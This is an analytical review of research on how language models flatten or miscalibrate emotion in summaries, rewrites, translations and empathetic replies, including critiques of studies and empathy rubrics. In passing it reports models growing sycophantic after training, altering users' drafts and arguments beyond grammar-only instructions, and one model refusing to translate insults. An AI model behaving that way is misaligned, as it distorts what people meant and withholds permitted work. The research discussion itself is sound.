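Two models with the same maximum score could still differ. A model that failed on all 50 replies might have a true failure rate as low as about 94%, at the 95% confidence level. A graded scale would help distinguish them more than a bigger sample would, for example by giving partial credit to a text that states the grievance but not whom it is against.

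### Linguistic distancing

Linguistic distancing is probably the easiest of the four failures to count, because it leaves traces in grammar. Psychologists already count something similar in what patients write. Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, studied messages from 3,727 clients of Talkspace, an online therapy service. They started from an existing measure that averages two proportions:

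- temporal distance = (past + future verbs) ÷ (past + future + present verbs)
- social distance = pronouns other than the first-person singular ÷ all pronouns

"I rang him four times about the damp and he laughed at me" has two past-tense verbs, which gives a temporal distance of 1. Two of its four pronouns are first-person singular, so its social distance is 0.5 and its overall score is 0.75. A faithful third-person summary, "She rang him four times about the damp and he laughed at her," scores 1, the maximum. "Repeated contact was made regarding damp" contains no pronouns, so the formula can't score it. Abdou and colleagues had to leave out messages without pronouns, which were 9.4% of their data.

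The formula works for people describing their own lives, but in a summary it penalises the change from "I" to "she" and ignores the most impersonal sentences.

A measure of abstractness might transfer better. In *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures*, Nook, Ahn and colleagues (2024) used one that sorts words into five levels, from verbs for a specific visible action, such as "walks", to nouns, which count as the most abstract. When they changed a passage about a frightening spider from "I am" to "he was" throughout, its abstractness score stayed at exactly 2.8125. A summary would therefore not be scored as more abstract merely for being in the third person. The drawback is that the measure treats every noun as highly abstract, including "hospital" and "damp".

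Abdou and colleagues also tried a model as a judge. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a definition of psychological distance and five levels to choose from. They then multiplied each level by the probability the model assigned to it and added the results to get a score between 1 and 5. Across messages, this score correlated at .51 with the word-count formula.

They then looked at the messages on which the two measures disagreed most. One client wrote, in the first person and the present tense, about feeling like an outside observer of their own life. The formula gave this message the lowest possible distance score, while the model gave it a high one. Another client left out the word "I" in a cheerful account of a day out, which the formula scored as maximally distant and the model as not distant at all. The model seems right in both cases. But an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama gave inconsistent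 results, so the model used as a judge has to be capable enough.

The choice of grammatical feature can also reverse the result. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models about 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500 in the same style, and compared the output with the human author's own continuation. GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, which fits the idea that models write impersonally. But it used passives that omit the agent, such as "the calls were ignored", at roughly half the human rate. A researcher who counted only passives would conclude that GPT-4o uses less distancing language than people do.

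A loss of pronouns may be a more reliable sign of distortion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models that revised people's essays reduced pronouns by 40 to 60%, whereas human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

### When a calm reply is the right one

Comparing a text's intensity with its source's works for renderings but can be badly misleading for replies, because a good reply to someone in distress is often calmer than their message.

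Therapists match their patients to some extent. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* (Koole and Tschacher, 2016) reviews evidence that therapists and patients tend to synchronize in vocal pitch, body movement and skin conductance. But a therapist who became as upset as the patient would probably be little help. A case study, *Exploring Conversational and Physiological Aspects of Psychotherapy Talk*, recorded a therapist whose bodily arousal was much lower and steadier than the client's, even while the therapist gently reflected her sadness and disappointment. This was only one session, but few people would say the therapist lacked empathy.

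Abdou and colleagues studied many more therapists. They scored 273,208 messages from 1,359 therapists for how distanced the therapist's own language was and how far the message encouraged the client to step back from the problem. Clients had milder symptoms in periods when their therapists encouraged them more to step back, but distance in the therapists' own language had no detectable relation to clients' symptoms.

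This is a correlation, and therapists may find it easier to suggest stepping back once a client is improving. Still, one of the messages invited the client to picture unhappiness as a wave and simply observe it. A comparison of sentiment would probably classify that message as attenuation.

Distanced language can also be a sign that someone is coping. Nook and colleagues analysed the thoughts that 217 people typed while looking at unpleasant pictures. When people were told to reinterpret a picture so as to feel less bad, their language became more distanced and more abstract. A reply that helps the tenant calm down might well use more distanced language and lead her to do the same, and both would count as worse on a distancing score.

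A fairer comparison for replies would separate the reply's own tone from the feeling it attributes to the person. "You're furious with him, and you're frightened for your daughter" is calm in tone but describes strong feelings. The comparison would be between how angry the tenant is and how angry the reply says she is. A sentiment classifier that scores the whole reply can't separate tone from attributed feeling, though a person or a capable model judge could try.

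### Does alignment training cause the distortions?

You et al. attribute the four failures to prevailing training and alignment practices. A low score for a finished chatbot can't establish this, because the model might have picked up neutral prose from the news reports and official documents it learned from, or the prompt might have asked for a short summary. To test the claim, researchers need to compare a model before and after the training said to cause the failures.

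Krasitskii and colleagues made this comparison for summaries, using two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They first trained the models on example summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then they applied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of texts, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from straying too far from where it started:

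objective = reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

A larger β pulls the model more strongly back towards the starting model. Krasitskii and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. The table gives sentiment variance beside ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | ROUGE-L |
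|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 0.210 | 35.8 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 36.7 |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 36.2 |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 36.8 |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 37.1 |

Preference training reduced the spread of sentiment every time, while ROUGE-L rose slightly. You and colleagues warn that strong results on conventional tests can mask a distortion like this. With β at 0.10, variance fell by 42%. Because variance squares distances, a typical summary's distance from the average fell by about 24%. Three human annotators who compared 50 pairs also found the RLHF summaries more neutral, rating them 2.1 on average and the earlier ones 3.4, where a lower number meant more neutral.

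Part of the proposed explanation is plausible. If some raters like "heartbreaking" in a summary and others dislike it, a reward model that averages their choices will favour a neutral word that nobody minds. But Krasitskii and colleagues mostly blame the KL penalty, which doesn't fit their own results. The penalty pulls the model towards the starting model, whose variance was 0.210, so a larger β should have kept the variance closer to that value, but the variance fell further.

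They also report that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words. But in their table, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 1, so 82% appears to be the share of the penalty's own influence that was negative. The same figure for the reward model was 58%. These figures don't show how much of the total negative influence each was responsible for.

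Krasitskii and colleagues' claim that Finnish and Hungarian lost more feeling than other languages has a similar gap, because it lacks each language's variance from before training. After training, English had the lowest variance of all eight languages (0.121, against 0.175 for Hungarian). The overall drop in feeling is more believable than the explanations for it, mainly because human raters also saw it.

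For linguistic distancing, Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned "base" models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the tuned models wrote denser prose with more nouns. This supports the view that post-training makes models more impersonal, at least for models from 2024.

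Their word counts are harder to reconcile with the idea that emotion is flattened. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama used "unease" at 63 times the human rate, and GPT-4o used "solace" at 95 times. Both words are emotional, though fairly mild and literary. Perhaps a tuned model would write that the tenant felt "a pang of unease", which attenuates the emotion while using more emotional words. A score that counted emotional words would not detect the attenuation.

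Two studies of the emotions that models themselves express or represent also suggest that post-training doesn't always flatten emotion. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. To compare them fairly, it gave each model the opening of a response and had it write the rest. In Gemma, post-training amplified expressions of distress. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) measured patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with 171 emotion words. Post-training made the patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and those for high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

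Neither study tested how faithfully a model portrays another person's feelings. Anthropic found that the same patterns track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story about that character, so a shift in those patterns might also affect how Claude portrays other people's feelings. Testing this would require a separate experiment.

Models may also smooth over conflict because developers train them to be agreeable, and there is some evidence that training does make them more agreeable. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry a user's stated opinion into its answer. These parts already existed in the base model, but the ten strongest early ones had more than twice as much effect after post-training (an average of 0.116, up from 0.051).

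However, agreeing with the tenant would mean joining her in condemning the landlord, which is the opposite of avoiding conflict. An agreeable model might play down the conflict when a newspaper or the landlord asks for the summary, and take the tenant's side when she asks. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same complaint and changing only who asks. Agreeableness would be a good explanation if the model's account of who was to blame changed with the reader, but caution would be a better one if the account was equally bland for everyone.

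As a remedy, You et al. propose making empathy an explicit part of training objectives, training signals and benchmarks. Krasitskii et al. tried a simple version of this by weakening the KL penalty on emotional words by 30%. Variance recovered from 0.121 to 0.158 and the annotators' average rose from 2.1 to 2.9, while ROUGE-L fell only from 36.8 to 36.5. But the method can't check whose emotion a word describes, so a summary that wrongly called the landlord furious and the tenant calm would still count as emotional.

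## Do other studies find such distortions, and for whom?

The drift towards neutral that Krasitskii and colleagues saw in summaries also appears when a model only rewords a text, and so has no reason to leave anything out. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal tested this on 50,000 tweets about climate change in a paper published in PNAS Nexus in February 2025. Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment* explains the method in its account of an earlier version of the work. GPT-4 rephrased the tweets, and the researchers scored the original and rephrased tweets with VADER, a dictionary that rates words from very negative to very positive and has rules for combining the ratings into one score between −1 and +1.

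Most of the rephrased tweets scored closer to neutral. Negative tweets lost more strength than positive ones, so the collection as a whole became more positive. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports that this happened with every model and prompt the researchers tried, including prompts to preserve the sentiment, and also with Amazon product reviews. When the researchers used rephrased tweets to repeat earlier studies of public feeling about climate change, they got notably different results.

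Some of this shift may come from the scoring. VADER gives extra weight to capital letters and exclamation marks, so a model that turned "I am SO ANGRY!!!" into "I am so angry" would lower the intensity score while keeping every word. A tweet can also get an extreme score by accident. The word "killing" in "Solar is killing it this year" looks very negative, and any sensible rewording would remove it. If people reworded the same tweets, their versions would show how much of the shift comes from rewording itself.

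The researchers propose a model that estimates the original sentiment from the rephrased tweet, and extra training that teaches a language model to keep the sentiment when it rephrases. The first could work for someone studying public opinion, since errors on individual tweets may average out, but it is less useful to the person who wrote the tweet. If GPT-4 turns a furious tweet and a mildly irritated one into the same sentence, nothing in that sentence shows which tweet it came from. Xin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Public Response Topics to the Centers for Disease Control*, found that rephrasing helped sort public comments on COVID-19 by topic, but they advise also reading the originals where sarcasm, distrust or anger matters.

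The evidence from argumentative writing is weaker. *CLEAR* (2025) measured the sentiment of arguments before and after Llama 3.1 improved them. The sentiment score fell by more than a fifth in about 46% of cases and rose by more than a fifth in about 27%. *CLEAR* concludes that the model tends to move texts towards a neutral tone. The counts don't show whether it does, because a lower score makes a positive text more neutral but a negative text less so. The average score also barely changed (from 13.2% to 11.4%).

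Two studies looked at what models add to a discussion. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Discourse* (2025) found that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote mostly neutral contributions to debates about climate change, while people were more polarised. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models reply to and continue climate posts from Twitter and Reddit. The models' text stayed close to the posts in meaning but weakened negative emotions, often making them neutral or even positive. The continuations are better evidence of distortion than the replies, because a calm reply to an angry post may be appropriate, but a continuation is supposed to keep the angry person's voice.

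Apparent cheerfulness can also be an artefact of the classifier. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites sensational text in calmer words, such as "reported" for "outrage". A classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.34 to 0.24, and its probability for joy rose from 0.37 to at least 0.42, although the system only made the wording neutral. The classifier had to divide its probability among six emotions, and joy was the closest match for plain wording.

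### What happens in translation

Translation is a harder test, because a translator can't keep the original words. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model each translated the passages, and professional literary translators then corrected the results (post-editing). The comparison also included a published human translation.

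They counted emotion using a list of Italian words associated with eight emotions. The last column below is their first count divided by their second.

| Version | Emotion words | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 738 | 2,218 | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 718 | 2,175 | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, post-edited | 745 | 2,279 | 32.7% |
| GPT-4 | 717 | 2,190 | 32.7% |
| GPT-4, post-edited | 728 | 2,232 | 32.6% |
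| Mistral | 636 | 2,026 | 31.4% |
| Mistral, post-edited | 731 | 2,253 | 32.4% |

The human translation has the most emotion words relative to its length, but the differences are small. Mistral used 14% fewer emotion words than the human translator, and its shorter translation accounts for more than half of that gap. Castaldo and colleagues conclude that post-editing brings the density of emotion closer to the human level. Based on these totals, that is true only for Mistral, but they calculated density sentence by sentence, which could give a different answer.

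The versions differed most in the most emotional sentences. Castaldo and colleagues took the 20 sentences with the highest emotional intensity in the human translation and counted each of these peaks as preserved if another version's intensity came within one standard deviation of it. GPT-3.5 preserved 5 peaks, and GPT-4 and Mistral preserved 6 each. After post-editing, the count rose to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4 but fell to 4 for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators working on Mistral's draft were too busy fixing errors to attend to emotion.

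These counts are too small to support much of an explanation. Their total is also unclear, since the published percentages (38% for 5 peaks, 62% for 8) fit a total of 13, not 20. The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. If a researcher picks the sentences where one version scores highest, almost any other version will score lower on them, including a second human translation. The study had no second human translation, and it didn't measure the emotion in Atwood's English. It therefore shows that the models differ from one Italian translator at that translator's most intense moments, but some of that difference would come from the choice of sentences alone.

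Castaldo and colleagues then ran a much larger test in the other direction. They took a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Italian science fiction from Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish stories, and translated the text into English twice, once with TowerPlus-2B, a small language model, and once with NLLB-200-600M, an older kind of translation system. Both translations contained *more* emotion words than the originals, and TowerPlus generally added more than NLLB. The differences were modest but statistically significant.

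This could partly reflect the dictionary, which researchers built for English and later adapted to other languages, so it may cover more of the emotion words in an English text. Castaldo and colleagues checked their results with two other methods and found that the direction of the shift depended on the method. The finding that the two systems mostly agreed on calm passages and diverged on emotional ones seems more secure.

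Neither experiment asked readers whether they noticed. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still prefer human translations, but that preference could have many causes besides emotion.

Wiśniewski and Czudy avoided comparing emotion across languages by translating texts out of English and back. They used 7,386 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled using a set of 22 emotions, three small models (EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters), and five intermediate languages (German, French, Spanish, Italian and Polish). They then used a classifier trained on the original comments to identify the emotions in the back-translated versions, and counted any fall in its F1 score as lost emotion.

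The average fall was 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model, prompt and classifier. With the best combination, the classifier scored 56.1% on the original comments, 54.8% on those translated through Spanish and 52.1% on those translated through Polish.

The averages conceal large differences between emotions. In the worst configuration for each emotion, desire lost 21.8 points, fear 17.5 and anger 15.7, though losses were usually smaller. With the best model and classifier, averaged over the five languages, desire lost about 2 points and fear almost nothing, but anger still lost nearly 10, more than any other emotion.

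Telling the models to preserve "the emotions, tone, and intensity" of the original hardly helped. EuroLLM improved by about a tenth of a point at most, while Aya and Gemma got slightly worse. The instruction did change the wording of 27% to 71% of the texts, sometimes a lot. For one comment translated through Polish, EuroLLM returned "I'm so nervous!" with the plain prompt and "I am so angry!" with the emotional one. For another, Gemma declined to translate a string of insults with the plain prompt and described it as offensive, but translated it in full, including the swearing, with the emotional prompt.

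A lower F1 score doesn't always mean that a reader would miss the emotion. The classifier learned from Reddit users' writing, so it could miss the anger in a comment that translation had made more formal but no less angry. The comments also went through two translations, while a normal user would see the effects of only one. Still, the loss is larger for anger than for most other emotions, and a general difficulty with translated English doesn't obviously explain that difference.

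### Recognising an emotion and writing it

A model that weakens anger may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but failed to express it. Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these abilities. They used the same YouTube transcripts as their earlier work on embeddings. Five models removed the emotion from each transcript and then put a specified emotion back in. For 277 transcripts per model, five people read the result and chose which of seven emotions it conveyed. The models also had to identify the emotion in the original transcripts and in their own texts.

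Jafari and colleagues report that the three scores that depend on identifying emotions correlated on average at .95 with each other but at only .73 with the score for writing emotions. They conclude that tests of understanding are a poor substitute for tests of writing.

The conclusion is reasonable, but those correlations support it only weakly because they come from just five models and depend on the scoring method. The .73 comes from a method that penalises a mistake less when the two emotions are similar. With ordinary F1 scores for the same five models, the average correlation is about .89, much closer to the .97 among the other three scores.

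The individual results are more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst of the five models at identifying emotions in the original transcripts, with an F1 score of 29%, but came third at writing them, with 65%. GPT-4o-mini was better at identifying them (34%) but the worst at writing them (60%). GPT-4.1, the best model overall, conveyed disappointment in 88% of its attempts but contentment in only 47%. Many errors confused contentment with joy. This would fit a model getting the kind of emotion roughly right but its degree wrong, although the human readers agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the confusion may be theirs.

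### Rewriting that adds emotion

Some studies have found the opposite of flattening. *LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing*, a conference paper, tested 11 models on 3,623 articles that the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service published between 2011 and 2023. Each model rewrote the headlines and articles, producing 39,853 new versions. These were more emotional than the originals, with a Cohen's *d* of .33 for headlines and .83 for articles.

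Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual texts vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of .83 means that the average rewritten article was more emotional than about 80% of the human ones. For headlines, the figure is about 63%. The effect on articles is large by the usual standards of the social sciences, and it appeared across different models.

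*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found something similar in essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students mostly changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5%, while the models raised the frequency of positive words by 37 to 54% and of negative words by 24 to 38%.

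Part of this rise is automatic, because the models also cut pronouns and determiners (words such as "the" and "this"). If a 200-word text has 10 emotional words and a model deletes 20 neutral ones, the share of emotional words rises from 5% to 5.6% without any change in feeling. This effect probably accounts for much less than half of the increase.

The essays also became less personal. The same paper reports that people drew more on their own experience, while model-written essays relied more on statistics and logic. So a text can gain emotional vocabulary while losing the writer's personal experience.

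### Flattening or miscalibration?

These results look contradictory, but the studies differ in several ways at once.

| Starting text | Task | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate tweets | Rephrase | Overall sentiment | Closer to neutral |
| Reddit comments | Translate and return | Whether a classifier recognised the emotion | Slightly worse, much worse for anger |
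| Amateur science fiction | Translate | Number of emotion words | More |
| Student essays | Revise | Density of emotion words | More, both positive and negative |
| Local news | Rewrite | Emotional expression | More |

The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. Overall sentiment subtracts negative words from positive ones, while an emotion-word count adds them together. Suppose a model turns the tenant's "I will never forgive that man" into "The experience left her frustrated and distressed, but she remains hopeful of a fair and respectful outcome." The word count would rise because the second version has far more emotion words. But its positive and negative words roughly cancel out, so the sentiment score would move towards neutral. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that her refusal to forgive has disappeared.

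Genre probably matters too. People often tweet about climate change because they feel strongly, so a rewrite has plenty of emotion to lose. News has less emotion to lose. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* used a classifier on the opening paragraphs of news articles and found that most were neutral.

The result can depend on the task, even within one genre. Rephrased Amazon reviews moved towards neutral, but UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes research in which models gave product reviews a positive framing when summarizing them. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading the summary than after reading the original review. Either change would be unhelpful to a customer who wrote an angry review to warn others.

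Only asking a model to preserve feeling seems to have little effect. That instruction didn't stop the shift in tweets and made almost no difference in translation. Specific guidance helped more, as the emotional changes in the student essays were smaller when the models had an expert's comments to work from. Asking for a change in emotion also works, as the system for calming sensational text shows, so a newsroom that asked for livelier copy would presumably get it.

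"Flattening" is therefore too narrow a term for these distortions. It fits what happens to strong feeling in personal posts, but 11 models made news more emotional. "Miscalibration" is a better term because the amount and kind of emotion in the output don't properly follow those in the source.

"Miscalibration" could fit almost any result. A more specific hypothesis is that models pull every text towards a similar, moderately emotional style, making furious texts calmer and dry ones warmer. This would explain why positive and negative tweets both moved towards the middle while news moved up. But no single study here has tested it, and the studies that found less emotion mostly used different measures from those that found more. A fair test would give one model a furious complaint and a dry official report about the same event, ask it to reword both, and score all four texts for sentiment,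 number of emotion words and human-rated intensity. People would have to reword both texts as well, since they might also drift towards the middle.

### Whose perspective changes most?

These distortions seem to affect angry people more than others. Negative tweets moved further towards neutral than positive ones, and in Wiśniewski and Czudy's best setup, translation preserved anger less well than any other emotion. Wang, Liu and colleagues report in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* that models asked to remove offensive language from Chinese texts often make them too polite, which distorts the tone and the writer's intent. Such rewrites should remove the insult but keep the writer's objection.

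Fear may persist through rewriting better than anger because it depends more on the events than on the wording. The system that calms sensational text reduced anger by about 29% but left fear roughly unchanged, which its developers attribute to stories about conflicts and disasters that remain frightening in plain words. In the tenant's account, "Her daughter spent Christmas in hospital" would still be frightening in the flattest summary, but the tenant's anger at the landlord depends on a few words that a model can easily replace.

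Such distortions also affect people with a definite opinion more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who used it to write much of the text, the share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher than among people without access. These heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access.

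Random assignment determined who had access to a model, but not who relied on it heavily. Perhaps people with no strong view about money were more willing to let a model write for them. The student essays avoid this problem because the students had taken a position before a model edited their text, and the models still changed the positions they expressed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

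The direction of a change can depend on which company made the model. AInauten's *AI altering meaning of users' drafts on issues from abortion to climate* describes a study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute of drafts about abortion, atheism, climate change and gender roles. Models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral tended to make the drafts more liberal, even when told to preserve the meaning. On X, a feature that uses Grok to explain posts leaned towards the pro-life side on abortion. Users who already share a model's leaning might never notice a problem, while those on the other side would find their position weakened, so an average over all users could show very little distortion.

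Rewriting may also hide differences in personality. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) correlated how often people used emotional words with their scores for personal distress, the tendency to become upset when others suffer. The correlation was .13 in the original texts. It fell to .06, .07 and .09 after Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rephrased them, and to .08, .06 and .12 when the models corrected only syntax and grammar.

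All six figures are lower than the original, which fits the idea that models overwrite individual habits. However, the original correlation was only .13, so personal distress accounted for less than 2% of the variation, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (.06 to .20 for the original, −.02 to .14 for Gemini's rephrasing). An individual reader would not notice the loss of such a weak signal, but it could matter to a psychologist studying thousands of texts. By contrast, words that draw distinctions correlated with personal distress at least as strongly after rephrasing as before in most cases.

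Research on social groups has mostly examined text that models write from scratch, where there is no person's account to distort. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, from 2024, classified the sentiment of sentences that models wrote about "we" and "they". It also trained older models, including GPT-2, on tweets by American partisans to see how their sentences changed. A model that writes warmly about "us" and coldly about "them" might also summarise complaints from the two groups differently, but it might not, since a summary has a source to follow.

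*Bias of AI-generated content*, also from 2024, did compare model output with human texts. Seven models wrote news articles on the same subjects as articles from The New York Times and Reuters. For each pair of articles, the researchers measured how much the sentiment of sentences about men differed between the two versions, did the same for sentences about women, and kept the larger difference. The average ranged from 0.14 for ChatGPT and a Cohere model to 0.17 for GPT-2.

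The paper calls this gender bias, but the measure ignores the direction of the differences. A model that made women sound slightly happier in half the articles and slightly sadder in the other half would get a clearly positive score without treating either sex worse. Keeping the larger of two differences raises the score further. The result therefore shows that the models wrote about men or women in a different tone than the human writers did, but not which group they treated worse.

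A researcher could test this directly by having a model summarize the tenant's complaint many times, changing only her name, age or nationality. People would then rate how angry she sounds in each summary and how clearly it holds the landlord responsible. Any consistent difference between the groups would have to come from the model.

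## How is the empathy of a single reply scored?

Researchers usually score a reply to someone in difficulty against a list of things an empathetic reply does, because there is no source text to compare it with. They choose the items, write a rubric (scoring instructions with examples) and have people use it to score some replies. Then they train a classifier on those scores, or give the rubric to a model judge, and combine the item scores into a total. Each of these choices affects what the total means.

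### The three parts of EPITOME

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, built a rubric called EPITOME for online forums where people in distress write posts and untrained strangers answer. Most existing scales were designed for face-to-face therapy. The team worked with clinical psychologists to adapt these scales to short written replies and settled on three components, each scored 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. Their example replies all answer someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

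| Component | What it covers | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | warmth, compassion or concern on the writer's part | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | understanding of what the person feels or has been through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | interest in what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

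The weak versions are vague, while the strong ones name a feeling or experience. A reply that only gives advice or facts gets 0 on all three, however useful it is.

Here are two replies to the tenant whose landlord laughed at her:

- Reply 1: "I feel really sad reading this. I understand how you feel."
- Reply 2: "It must have been humiliating to be laughed at when you were trying to protect your daughter. What happened?"

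| | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reply 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In Reply 1, the writer expresses sadness and mentions understanding without showing any. In Reply 2, the writer expresses no feeling but infers what the laugh meant to the tenant and asks a generic question. The totals are equal, even though Reply 2 would suit only the tenant, while almost anyone with a problem could be sent Reply 1.

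A reply can even score well without fitting the message it answers. Suppose someone answered the tenant with the three strong examples from the table: "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" By the definitions, this would probably get 6 out of 6, even though it doesn't mention the landlord, the damp or her daughter.

EPITOME also assumes that a human wrote the reply. Describing a similar experience, such as one's own anxiety attacks, counts as a strong interpretation. A chatbot that invented such attacks would get the full 2 points, although Concannon and Tomalin expect such a claim to make it seem less empathetic.

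### From labels to automatic scores

Sharma and colleagues hired eight freelancers and trained them through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. The freelancers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and highlighted the words that justified each label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.69, compared with about 0.60 in earlier studies of face-to-face therapy.

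| Component | None (0) | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 5,690 | 3,844 | 609 |
| Interpretations | 7,178 | 293 | 2,672 |
| Explorations | 7,737 | 871 | 1,535 |

A point means different things for different components. Only 6% of replies got a 2 for emotional reactions. For interpretations, 2s outnumbered 1s by nine to one, so scoring that component was close to answering a yes-or-no question.

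The researchers then trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One copy of RoBERTa reads the post, another reads the reply, and another layer connects them. On TalkLife, the classifiers chose the right level 80% of the time for emotional reactions, 87.5% for interpretations and 87% for explorations. These figures look better than they are because the labels are unevenly distributed. A classifier that always answered "none" would have scored 73% on explorations, and two simpler models in the comparison got exactly the results that strategy would produce.

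Some errors came from stock phrases. The classifiers sometimes labeled "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation, and sometimes missed a "Sorry to hear that!" followed by many instructions.

More worryingly, a version that never saw the post was only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate on TalkLife. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 study that similarly found that models tend to ignore what the support seeker wrote. Part of the cause may be that the human labels also depend mostly on the reply, since anyone can recognise "This must be terrifying" as an interpretation without knowing what "this" is. Whether the cause is the classifier or the labels, the score is a poor measure of whether the reply suits the person.

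Prompting a language model to score replies avoids the need to train a classifier, but the scores can be very different from a classifier's. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored the same replies from three small models with EPITOME classifiers and with GPT-5-mini, which was given the original labelling instructions. The table shows the sum of each scorer's averages for the three components.

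| Model that wrote the replies | Total from classifiers | Total from GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.47 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.62 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.29 | 4.25 |

Even the top-scoring model changes with the scorer, though the gaps between models are small. The two scorers disagreed most about interpretations, where the classifier's averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.46 and GPT-5-mini's from 1.75 to 1.88. People did not label these replies, so it is unclear which scorer was closer. The classifier, which learned from forum users, may miss interpretations in a chatbot's prose, or GPT-5-mini may score them too high. A score of "4 out of 6 on EPITOME" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scorer produced it.

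### Should the parts be added up?

Adding the three scores treats their points as interchangeable, which can hide differences in how people respond to a reply. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges, where the average total was only 1.09 out of 6. Replies with strong empathy generally got 45% more "likes" from the person seeking support than replies with none. Replies with strong explorations, however, got 44% fewer likes and 47% more answers, presumably because people respond to a question by answering it. These are correlations, but they suggest that two replies with equal totals can lead to quite different conversations. Reporting the three scores separately keeps this information and takes no extra work.

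A rubric can also subtract points. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* used a model to rate people's side of supportive conversations on six behaviours, each from 1 to 5. The total adds the ratings for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and demonstrating understanding, then subtracts the ratings for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions, so it can run from −12 to +12.

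The advice "Write to the council" earns nothing under EPITOME and could lose points under the six-behaviour rubric for being unsolicited. A judge can tell whether the tenant asked what to do only by reading her message.

The same study tested whether people notice differences in score by asking 150 of them which of two conversations showed better empathic communication. When the scores differed by 1 point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They chose it 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points and 93% when they differed by 10. A 1-point lead for one chatbot over another on this scale is therefore too small for readers to notice.

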